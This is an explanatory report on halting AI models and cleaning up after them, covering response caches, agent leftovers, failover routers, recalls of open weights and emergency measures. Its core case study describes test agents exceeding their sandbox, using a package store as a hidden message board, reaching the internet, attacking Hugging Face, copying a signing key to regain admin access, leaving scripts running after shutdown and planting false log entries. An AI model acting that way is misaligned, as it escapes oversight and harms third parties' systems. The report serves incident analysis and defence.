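### Two kinds of cache

A cache stores past results so that a system doesn't have to repeat work. AI services use two kinds, which behave differently after the model is stopped.

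A prompt cache stores intermediate results of a model's computation. Many requests begin with the same text, such as ten pages of instructions for a company's support bot. The model converts each token of that text into numbers that it uses while writing its answer, and the server keeps those numbers for the next request that begins the same way. Only that model can use these numbers, so the cache is useless once inference stops.

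A response cache stores finished answers. When a new request matches an earlier one, the cache returns the stored answer without contacting the model. Some caches need an exact match, while others accept a question with a similar meaning. Customers and gateway companies can run response caches too, often without the provider knowing.

Suppose a model receives a million requests a day and a response cache answers 30 percent of them, or 300,000. Each stored answer expires 24 hours after the model wrote it, and the answers' ages are evenly spread. After a halt the model adds no new answers, so the cache empties steadily over the next 24 hours. It is half full on average, so it serves about 150,000 answers after the halt, half of them in the first seven hours. The other 850,000 requests that day fail or go to another model.

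This assumes that the 24 hours start when the model writes the answer. Some caches restart the period each time someone requests an answer, so a popular answer could stay cached indefinitely.

Whether this matters depends on why the provider halted the model. If the model was giving dangerous medical advice, another 150,000 answers could hurt people. If it was too good at hacking, stored answers to common questions are mostly harmless. A response cache can also mislead people who are checking whether the halt worked, because a halted model still appears to answer familiar questions. They can avoid this by asking something nobody could have asked before.

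### What an agent leaves behind

Agents leave more behind than chatbots because they act on other systems.

| What remains | Why it still works | How to clean it up |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | An ordinary timer starts them | Disable the schedule, then review each job |
| Deployed code | It runs like any other program | Stop it and rebuild the machine from a clean copy |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys and accounts stay valid until they expire or somebody revokes them | Revoke them, and replace any key that can create new ones |
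| Memory files | The next agent can read the notes and continue the work | Move them out of agents' reach, then review them |
| Tasks handed to other models | Those models have their own weights | Trace and cancel each task |

Deleting everything an agent made would often be a mistake. A shop's agent might have written a script that adjusts prices every night, and the shop may want to keep it. If the agent also wrote half the payroll software, deleting its work could leave staff unpaid. The shop needs a record of what the agent made to decide what to keep.

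Automatic failover can keep a task going even when nobody wants it to. Many companies put a router between their software and several models. If the first model returns an error or takes too long, the router sends the same request to the next one. For an agent, that request usually includes the task history and a list of the tools the agent may use. The second model can therefore continue the first one's plan within seconds, without anyone deciding that it should.

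A typical router cannot distinguish a halt from an ordinary outage. Providers could return a distinct error for a model withdrawn for safety reasons. Customers could then set their routers to send simple questions to another model but hold agents' tasks until someone reviews them.

The order of the clean-up matters because some leftovers can recreate others. A sensible order is:

1. Turn off failover and block new runs, so that nothing restarts what the responders stop.
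2. Stop the running agents and cut their machines off from the network.
3. Copy the logs and storage, which the responders will need to find everything else.
4. Revoke credentials, starting with keys that can issue new ones.
5. Disable scheduled jobs, remove unwanted code and rebuild the affected machines.
6. Move memory files out of reach and cancel tasks handed to other models.
7. Warn outside organizations whose systems or credentials the agents used.

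Clearing the response caches doesn't depend on any of these steps. If the answers themselves are dangerous, it should happen first.

### The July 2026 break-in

The best-documented clean-up so far followed OpenAI's July 2026 test of its models' hacking skills, which it ran with some safeguards turned off. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but they exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages, got online and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat.

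METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with help from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

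#### A first clean-up that failed

OpenAI had at least three warnings before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of its teams noticed an agent's message-board activity and some forbidden internet access around May 26. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

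Late on July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the store and took it down. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline, saved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and had a new store running early on July 6. The switch erased the agents' messages. Those leading the incident response still didn't appreciate the significance of the message board, and OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7.

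OpenAI removed what the agents had left behind and fixed the flaw they had used, but the effect lasted about two days because the company was still running the same research model in much the same conditions. Agents reached the internet just after midnight on July 8 and had a new message board that afternoon.

#### How long the second response took

These times come from OpenAI, except for the time of the last recorded action at Hugging Face, which comes from Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

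| Step | From (UTC) | To (UTC) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face ends the intrusion | First confirmed leak from its production machines, July 11, 04:38 | Last recorded action, July 13, 14:14 | About 58 hours |
| OpenAI gets the alert that starts its response | Agents reach the internet, July 8, 00:06 | July 19, 12:03 | 11.5 days |
| OpenAI begins stopping the runs | The alert | July 19, 17:37 | 5.5 hours |
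| OpenAI deletes an administrator account made by an agent | An agent creates it, July 19, 16:48 | July 20, 00:55 | 8 hours |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | Hugging Face announces the break-in, July 16 | July 20 | 4 days |
| OpenAI shuts down the last known version of the research model's family | The alert | July 29 | 10 days |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security signals, with catching the attack. But the agents had already been active over a weekend. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze, several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had connected them or raised their priority. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within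 minutes on any day.

OpenAI took much longer. The July 19 alert came about 98 percent of the way through the period between agents reaching the internet and OpenAI starting to stop them. The alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and responders initially saw no link to Hugging Face. They found the link partly by luck. Willison (2026) describes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* how OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials during its investigation and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked them because its attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation, so the companies might have made the connection anyway.

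Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13 by cutting off network access, but most had already stopped running. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time, including all 11 that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs. Hugging Face's 58 hours are therefore a poor guide to how quickly it could have stopped the attack if most of the agents had still been running.

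OpenAI could stop the runs directly because they were on its own machines, but it took five and a half hours to begin stopping them. During that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's storage services. OpenAI had to treat them all as compromised, so stopping the runs sooner would have reduced the clean-up.

In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also began rebuilding the affected machines and databases. Later that day they blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off all outbound network access for this kind of research.

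Clean-up should deal with keys before accounts, because anybody with a signing key can make new passes. On July 13, agents copied a key that the package store used to sign administrator passes. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found the key material in readable storage and used it to make themselves administrators again. Deleting their accounts would not have kept them out for long, and halting the first model on July 13 would not have prevented the later agents from using the key.

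Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the agents had touched. They first tried hosted models, but those models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines and that no provider could withdraw, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

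**Halting the model.** OpenAI found it harder to account for every version of the research model than to stop the test. By July 23 its staff had reported that all work with the model's family was shut down, and the company had locked the weights. OpenAI says it ended all training and inference for the main model and its derivatives on July 25. Forlini quotes a public update of July 28 in which OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. The next day the company shut down another, little-used version from the same family. The update was about the main model, so it wasn't necessarily wrong. But if a developer can overlook a version running on its own machines during a company-wide emergency, it will find copies elsewhere much harder to track.

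GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in service. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to the research model and argues that the safeguards on its public products would have made such behavior far less likely. That is a reasonable basis for halting only the research model, although the evidence comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments.

#### What the agents passed on

METR's investigation shows how work continued after individual agents had stopped. The agent that started the main message board had a limited budget, so it sent a compressed file of its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. Other agents left background scripts to report to the board after the agents had shut down, and at least a few of these worked. After July 13, a later group of agents found the board and copied some of the first group's methods.

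The agents could all read and write to the same storage, so stopping any one of them made little difference. The shared storage had much the same effect as failover, though no router passed these tasks on. To end the work, OpenAI had to stop all the agents and block access to the shared notes before starting new agents.

#### How far to trust these accounts

METR didn't examine OpenAI's response, so OpenAI is the only source for most of the response times. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its key findings, and OpenAI's dates for the attack on Hugging Face broadly match those Hugging Face recovered independently. METR's evidence about the agents is more independent, but OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove confidential details. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and they expect it made errors they didn't catch.

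#### What OpenAI plans to change

OpenAI is building tools that can stop every test of a given type at once. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

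The new default probably matters more than the faster alert. On June 27 a monitor worked, responders understood roughly what was happening, and they let the test continue. Under the new rule, that alert would have led to a pause if it had counted as severe, because it was not a false alarm.

### Text that carries over to other models

A model's outputs can affect later models even after a thorough clean-up. Companies sometimes deliberately train on another model's answers, as in distillation. They also do so by accident, when they collect training data from public websites that contain text the model wrote. Halting the model doesn't remove that text, and once a later model has trained on it, deleting the original page doesn't change the later model's weights.

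The OpenAI incident includes a possible example. Willison dates the start of the research model's training to June 11, when the package store already contained messages from earlier agents that the model could find. OpenAI believes that training rewarded this kind of improvised communication and probably made the model more likely to use it during the July tests. If so, erasing the messages on July 6 didn't remove the habit, because it was already in the weights. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the model had also trained with an official tool for working with other agents, which could have taught it the same habit. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without access to the messages.

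People can also carry a model's behavior to another model by hand. Some users who were attached to a persona in GPT-4o have reported recreating it in other companies' models. They paste in a saved prompt describing the persona's name, manner and history with them, sometimes along with old conversations.

This is plausible, since language models readily play a character that a prompt describes, but the evidence that the persona itself survives is weak. It comes mainly from users' accounts, and people who miss a companion may be inclined to see a resemblance. In a better test, users would compare the old model, the new model with the saved prompt, and the new model with a generic friendly prompt, without knowing which was which.

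A prompt that makes a new model imitate GPT-4o can't transfer GPT-4o's weights or any ability the new model lacks, but it could bring back GPT-4o's way of talking. That would matter if the developer had withdrawn GPT-4o for flattering users or encouraging their delusions. The new model's developer could train it to resist such prompts, but this would also interfere with harmless role-play and fiction.

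### What these precautions cost

**Short cache lifetimes.** Suppose the provider in the earlier example cuts the lifetime of stored answers from 24 hours to one, and the share of requests answered from the cache falls from 30 to 20 percent. After a halt, the cache would serve about 4,200 old answers instead of 150,000. But the model would have to answer 800,000 requests a day instead of 700,000, so the provider would pay for 14 percent more inference even if it never ordered a halt.

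It is usually better to label each stored answer with the model that produced it, and delete a model's answers when it is halted, than to give all answers a short lifetime. This approach takes almost no extra work and lets answers stay cached for a long time in normal use. Short lifetimes make more sense for caches that customers run, because the provider can't delete those answers. The provider can set a maximum lifetime in its contracts but would have to trust customers to follow it.

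**Expiring credentials.** On July 9 OpenAI's agents obtained access passes to the package store that would have worked for a year, until July 2027, unless somebody revoked them. The agents also found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in a public data set. Expiry dates would limit how long such credentials remain useful.

Like leases on models, short-lived credentials stop legitimate work when a renewal fails. An agent on an eight-hour job with one-hour credentials needs at least seven renewals, and one failure could leave the job half done. Credentials that last slightly longer than the job avoid most of this trouble. Expiry does little good if an attacker has the key that signs new credentials, so signing keys need much stronger protection than the credentials.

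**Logging.** Without logs, neither company could have worked out what the agents had done. Storing logs is fairly cheap, but analyzing them may be expensive. METR's six-day investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided for free, to analyze some 1,300 agents' records and more than 70,000 messages and files. A small company could not easily afford that. The logs also have to be stored where agents can't change them. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 percent of the records they examined, though all the ones they noticed were small tests.

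Logs can also expose customers' private conversations and passwords. Hugging Face avoided sending its attack logs to another company by analyzing them on its own machines. For routine use, a provider could keep a long-term record of only the accounts an agent creates, the jobs it schedules, the credentials it receives and the tasks it hands to others. Responders could do most of the clean-up from that record, and the provider could delete the conversations much sooner.

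## Published and leaked weights

OpenAI could clean up after its agents because they ran on machines it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such control over the copies, and often doesn't know who has them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two of OpenAI's 2025 releases. The company could undo its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, but it had no way to undo the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. At that rate, each day a developer waits before withdrawing a model adds about 100,000 downloads, although many of these are probably repeat downloads by automated systems.

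The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers, concludes that nobody can recall every copy of a model once its weights are public. The sites that host the model can remove it, which deters many casual misusers, but motivated people can still get a copy that somebody has kept or uploaded elsewhere. The developer also can't make users install a fix.

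### From one upload to thousands of models

A release usually starts on a hub, a website that stores models for others to download. The leading hub is Hugging Face. The developer loses control of the model in steps as other people copy and change the file.

| Step | What happens | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The developer posts the weights on a hub | Nothing yet, since it can still delete the page |
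| Download | People save the file on their own machines | Any way to watch, limit, update or end the use of those copies |
| Mirroring | Some of them upload the file elsewhere | The ability to end new downloads by deleting the original |
| Compression | Someone rounds the weights so that they need less memory | Expensive hardware as a barrier, and exact matching as a way to find copies |
| Fine-tuning | Someone trains the model further | Built-in safeguards, and safety tests that still describe the model |
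| Merging | Someone combines it with other models | A clear line of descent, and a clear idea of who is responsible |

The download is the most important step because none of the controls a developer has over a hosted model works on a downloaded copy, as Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

One person is enough to create a mirror. If each downloader independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of uploading the file again, the chance that nobody has done so after 5,000 downloads is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 percent.

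Hubs can find exact copies by their hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different hash. Compression changes nearly all the numbers but leaves the model's behavior much the same, so a hub that blocks the original's hash will miss a compressed version.

Toh and Jain cite several studies in which researchers removed safety training from open-weight models at little expense, so the developer's safety tests may not apply to fine-tuned versions.

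The simplest merge averages two models number by number. Suppose two people fine-tune the same base *W*, producing *W* + *D*₁ and *W* + *D*₂, and a third person averages the results. The merged model is *W* + (*D*₁ + *D*₂)/2, which contains the whole base and half of each person's changes. A fault in the base will probably survive, and the third person may know little about how the other two trained their models.

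A July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face contained about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded links between parent models and their derivatives, according to *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps some of these family trees, including that of an IBM model with 146 derivatives. Many people use derivatives instead of originals. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned versions account for 21 percent of Hugging Face downloads, versions with further general training for 16 percent, and compressed versions for 4 percent.

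These counts are more than a year old and depend on uploaders recording which model they started from, so the true numbers today are almost certainly higher. The counts also leave out every copy on a private machine.

### Four withdrawals

Companies have withdrawn open-weight models, in whole or in part, at least four times since 2024.

| Model | What the company removed | What stayed available |
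|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 (2024) | The weights | Users' copies, and a commercial host's service |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2024) | The official page on Hugging Face | Users' copies on the same hub |
| VibeVoice (2025) | The code for generating speech | Official weights for a smaller version, and users' copies of the code and a larger version |
| Gemma (2025) | Access through Google's AI Studio website | The weights, and access through an API |

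Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it within hours. Android Authority reported that the team apologized for missing a required test for toxic output and said it was unfamiliar with the new release process. But several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The hosting company OctoAI had also just put the model online. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* acknowledged the withdrawal but still invited people to try the model, which OctoAI listed as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so someone checking hosts for the name WizardLM would have missed it.

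Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on data from an index that included links to child abuse images. Runway ML removed the model from Hugging Face in August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway calling this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, though the removal came days after a researcher had asked the company why the model was still public. Users had a replacement page on Hugging Face by September 7, and the site's *SD v1.5 community* shows 2.36 million downloads for it. ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers another copy as an archive.

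VibeVoice can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four artificial voices. Microsoft released it on August 25, 2025 and removed the code on September 5, after finding people using it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). It left a smaller version's weights online, and Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face shows 35,100 downloads of them. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* is a mirror that restores the deleted code from another user's copy. Microsoft had released everything under the permissive MIT License, so it probably can't require AEmotion Studio to take the mirror down. The larger version is missing from Microsoft's list of models, but other users still host copies, including *VibeVoice*, which was made from another user's copy.

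Google removed Gemma from AI Studio in November 2025, after the model invented a false claim about Senator Marsha Blackburn. Google said it hadn't meant Gemma for consumers with factual questions, and it kept the model available to developers (Android Authority, *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*, 2025). Blackburn objected that the model "has not been contained", since developers had already built the weights into hundreds of applications (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). She was right, although removing Gemma from a public website did address the narrower problem of ordinary users mistaking it for a source of facts. Blackburn also wrote in her letter to Google that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, but that figure is more likely the number of downloads, many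 of them repeats.

None of these companies appears to have made a serious attempt to remove every copy. Google and Microsoft left official weights online, and Runway described its removal as housekeeping. The four cases are therefore strong evidence that copies survive an ordinary withdrawal, but they don't show what a determined effort to remove them could achieve. A surviving copy may have few users. The re-upload of the larger VibeVoice model had three downloads in the previous month, while the replacement for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was easy to find and very popular.

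### Leaked and stolen weights

A leak creates the same problem without the developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta had chosen who could receive the weights, but it had no technical means of stopping recipients from passing them on.

A developer whose model leaks has a stronger basis than Microsoft had with VibeVoice for demanding that hubs and hosts remove the weights, because the developer never gave the public permission to share them. Established companies will often comply, but anonymous users have less reason to.

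Theft could be worse than a public leak because the developer might not know about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief could remove the model's safeguards and would not face the commercial or reputational pressure that a company does. If the developer stopped running the model, the thief might be the only one still using it.

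The size of the weights file gives developers some protection against theft. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes even when compressed to 4 bits per weight. Sending that much data takes about 11 hours at 100 megabits per second and 46 days at 1 megabit per second. Developers can therefore make theft slower and easier to notice by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that store the weights. This would hardly affect users, because text answers need very little data. Other defenses take longer to build. According to the International AI Safety Report, securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years.

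### Hardware, hubs and hosts

People who have downloaded a model still need a machine that can run it. The memory needed for the weights, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight.

| Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | One consumer graphics card |
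| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | One 80 GB data-center chip |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | At least seven 80 GB chips |

In practice a trillion-weight model needs more than seven chips, because it also needs memory for the conversation it is processing. Few people own that much hardware, so most users rely on hosts, companies that run open-weight models and sell access to them. A host can stop a model at its gateway or servers, just as a developer can. If the main hosts agreed to stop a very large model, most of its users could lose access within hours. The same agreement would have much less effect on a 30-billion-weight model, because anyone with a good gaming computer can run it.

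Even for large models, the users who remain after a halt matter, because a small share of use can cause most of the harm, as in the first section's example. The people most determined to misuse a model are also the most likely to find their own hardware. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the misuse of the largest open-weight models. But they warn that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

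Hosts and developers are also spread over several countries. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). Halting a leading open-weight model could therefore require Chinese and American companies to cooperate while their governments are arguing over distillation and chips.

Hubs can prevent new downloads but can't control copies that people already have. They also have to decide which models to remove. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. In early October it took down a modified version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that the person who made it had advertised for offensive hacking. Similar models by the same person stayed up, and Hugging Face did not explain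 the difference. Its rules ban models designed for unauthorized access or malicious code, but the removal of a model's safeguards doesn't prove that it was designed for either.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the result to everyone is a different matter. That distinction is the best argument for takedowns, which take little effort and keep a dangerous model away from people who wouldn't go to much trouble to get it.

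When a hub deletes models, users can upload them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes people uploading models to Hugging Face after another hub had deleted them. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models through torrents, which let downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another instead of relying on a central server. A torrent stops working when nobody online has the complete file, so the site's claim that its links "can never be taken down" is an exaggeration, but a popular model could stay available for many years.

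Users who lose their host could also pool their hardware. In decentralized inference, each machine holds a few of the model's layers and sends its results over the internet to the next machine. A 500 GB model would need at least 21 consumer cards with 24 GB each. If each transfer takes 50 milliseconds, the group produces about one token a second, and a 500-token answer takes nearly nine minutes. Few people would wait that long while a host offers the same model at normal speed, but some might after a halt. Stopping the group would be difficult if several machines held each layer, because losing one machine would only slow the group down.

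### What developers can do instead of a recall

Since developers can't recall a published model, they have to do most of their safety work before publishing it. They can release the model in stages, keep dangerous material out of its training data, and make its derivatives easier to trace.

In a staged release, the developer gives a few users access first and publishes the weights later, if at all. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. According to the framework that Z.AI wrote with the safety organization Concordia AI (Tse and colleagues), vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Broader access and an API followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until then, the company could have stopped the model. The early stages gave defenders time to prepare, but they didn't prevent someone from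 removing the safeguards once the weights were out, as happened with the version that Hugging Face took down in October.

Proposals differ on whether every model should be allowed to reach the last stage, when its weights are published. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, would allow publication when credible evidence shows that the developer can manage the risks. Toh and Jain would never allow it for models at or near the frontier, and would have independent bodies decide which models those are. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of a model that crosses certain red lines. If a model crosses one after its release, they would leave the response to the rest of society, because the developer can no longer do much.

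Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. This can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning than defenses added after training, according to the International AI Safety Report. Casper and colleagues describe a method that used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best for whole scientific fields, such as the biology relevant to weapons. It works less well for general tendencies such as toxicity, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. It is also hard to filter out knowledge of hacking without making the model worse at defending computers. Users can sometimes supply the missing information by giving the model documents or a search tool.

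A filtered model has one fewer ability that might make it necessary to stop it. But filtering can't remove a fault that nobody has thought of, and unexpected faults are one of the main reasons to want a recall.

Provenance tools identify the model that another was derived from, using patterns in its weights or a watermark that the developer added. With a reliable tool, a hub could search for a faulty model's derivatives even if their uploaders hadn't recorded the parent. *Witness Overlap* (2026) presents a method for tracing descent within model families. Its language-model test set contains 160 derivatives of 16 base models, but the largest base has only about 8 billion weights, less than a hundredth the size of a trillion-weight model. Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat current provenance methods with some effort. The tools also can't find a copy that its owner never uploads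 or offers to others.

Society can also prepare for models that nobody can recall. The International AI Safety Report's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, keeping backups offline, and fixing software flaws before attackers use them. These measures protect against any model, including stolen ones, but there is still little evidence about how well they work against AI-assisted attacks.

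### Measures for a wider emergency

If a dangerous model were already running in many countries and some of its operators refused to stop it, takedowns and cooperation from hosts would not be enough. Governments would need controls over hardware or networks.

According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), governments would have to prepare well in advance for a coordinated halt by tracking AI chips, bringing them together in monitored data centers and limiting the publication of powerful models. Chip leases could also help, since they cover downloaded models too.

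Monitoring data centers and shutting them down when necessary could work fairly well against a trillion-weight model, because such a model needs expensive chips that governments could plausibly track. It would do little about a 30-billion-weight model unless governments also controlled graphics cards in homes and offices, which would be far more intrusive. Even controlling only data centers has serious drawbacks. Shutting one down stops everything else that runs there, and whoever controls the monitored data centers gains a lot of power over everyone who depends on them.

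Michael Vermeer's 2025 RAND paper on countering a rogue AI considers more extreme measures for an AI that has spread around the world and is acting against human interests.

| Measure | What might keep running | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse disables electronics and power grids | Shielded machines, and any outside the affected area | Loss of power, water and hospital care, and a risk of nuclear war |
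| A global internet shutdown | Copies on local machines | Loss of payments, communications and much of the emergency response |
| Specialized software or AI that hunts the rogue system | Copies that are offline or well defended | Damage to the computers it enters, and a risk of losing control of the hunter too |

None of these measures looks dependable. Shutting down the power grid might not even stop large data centers at first, because they have backup power. An internet shutdown could separate copies of a rogue AI from one another and from their targets, but it would not stop any of the copies from running.

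These measures also make sense only for an AI that is actively causing a global disaster. A downloaded model that answers questions does nothing until somebody uses it, and most of its users are harmless. If criminals were using such a model, finding them or protecting their targets would do far less damage than these measures would.

### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open weights accept that a release is permanent, and many consider that a benefit. Their most direct argument is that a release can have little marginal risk, meaning it adds little to the risk that already exists. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model,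 but DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, already available to download, performed about as well. On this argument, keeping the model private would have barely hindered people seeking a weapon and would have denied researchers and businesses a useful tool.

This argument is strong when applied to a single release but weaker when applied to many. The International AI Safety Report warns that small increases in risk can accumulate even if each one looks acceptable. If each of 20 releases raises the total risk by 3 percent, the final risk is 81 percent higher than the original, even though each developer can truthfully say its own release added only a little risk. The argument also doesn't help the first developer to publish a model with a new dangerous ability, because no comparable open model exists yet. Comparing abilities can also miss faults specific to one model, such as a hidden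 trigger that makes it misbehave.

How much a first release adds depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report put the lag at less than a year. By July, a common estimate was three to six months, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at "only several months". These estimates are for general ability, so the lag in a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

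Halting a closed model achieves less when open models are close behind. If Anthropic withdrew a model because it was too good at hacking, people might be able to download one with similar skills within a year. Supporters of open release can reasonably conclude that keeping the best models closed only delays the problem. Their critics can reply that the delay is valuable, because defenders can use those months to fix vulnerable software and nobody can recall the open model once it is released. Both are right, and the delay's value depends on how well defenders use it.

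Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, repeat its safety tests and look for flaws without asking permission. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. A developer could instead give researchers private access to the weights, but it would then choose who checks its claims. But if researchers find a flaw in published weights, it stays in every copy whose owner doesn't install the fix.

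Hugging Face's staff ended up using an open-weight model to analyze a break-in at the company, which supported the argument that such models can help defenders. Perrigo reports that dozens of companies, led by NVIDIA, then formed an alliance to develop open AI tools for cybersecurity, and that many of them signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Closed developers could offer vetted defenders a version with fewer refusals, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

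Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that he had never supported a ban. He worried that attackers have a built-in advantage over defenders in some biological and cyber attacks, and he wanted the government to test all models above a certain level of ability, whether open or closed, before release. Both sides have a commercial interest. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models and has since moved to buy Hugging Face, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei's proposal would still allow developers to publish weights, but it would require test results before publication, the only point when developers can act on them.

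The resilience argument for open weights is the hardest to reconcile with a halt. Businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost it on June 12 because of a dispute they had no part in. A company running an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept working. Open weights also save users money, let them keep sensitive data in-house, and help prevent a few companies or governments from controlling access to AI. The Singapore Consensus warns that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power. But a hospital can rely on its copy only because nobody else can switch it off, and that is also true of a criminal's copy.

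Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They may be right that an open model is no more likely than a closed one to act against its users. But an open model that did so would be much harder to stop, which matters even if this is unlikely to happen.

The case for publishing is strong for a model that is well behind the frontier and no more dangerous than others people can already download. It is much weaker for the first open model with a seriously dangerous ability, because the developer can wait and publish later if defenses improve but can't undo publishing too early.

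## Who may order a halt, and which deployments the rules reach

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the bill did not become law. It covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, and would have had to write down when it would do so. A full shutdown meant ending the model's training and all use of the copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. A company that had published a model's weights would therefore not have broken this rule just because other people were running copies.

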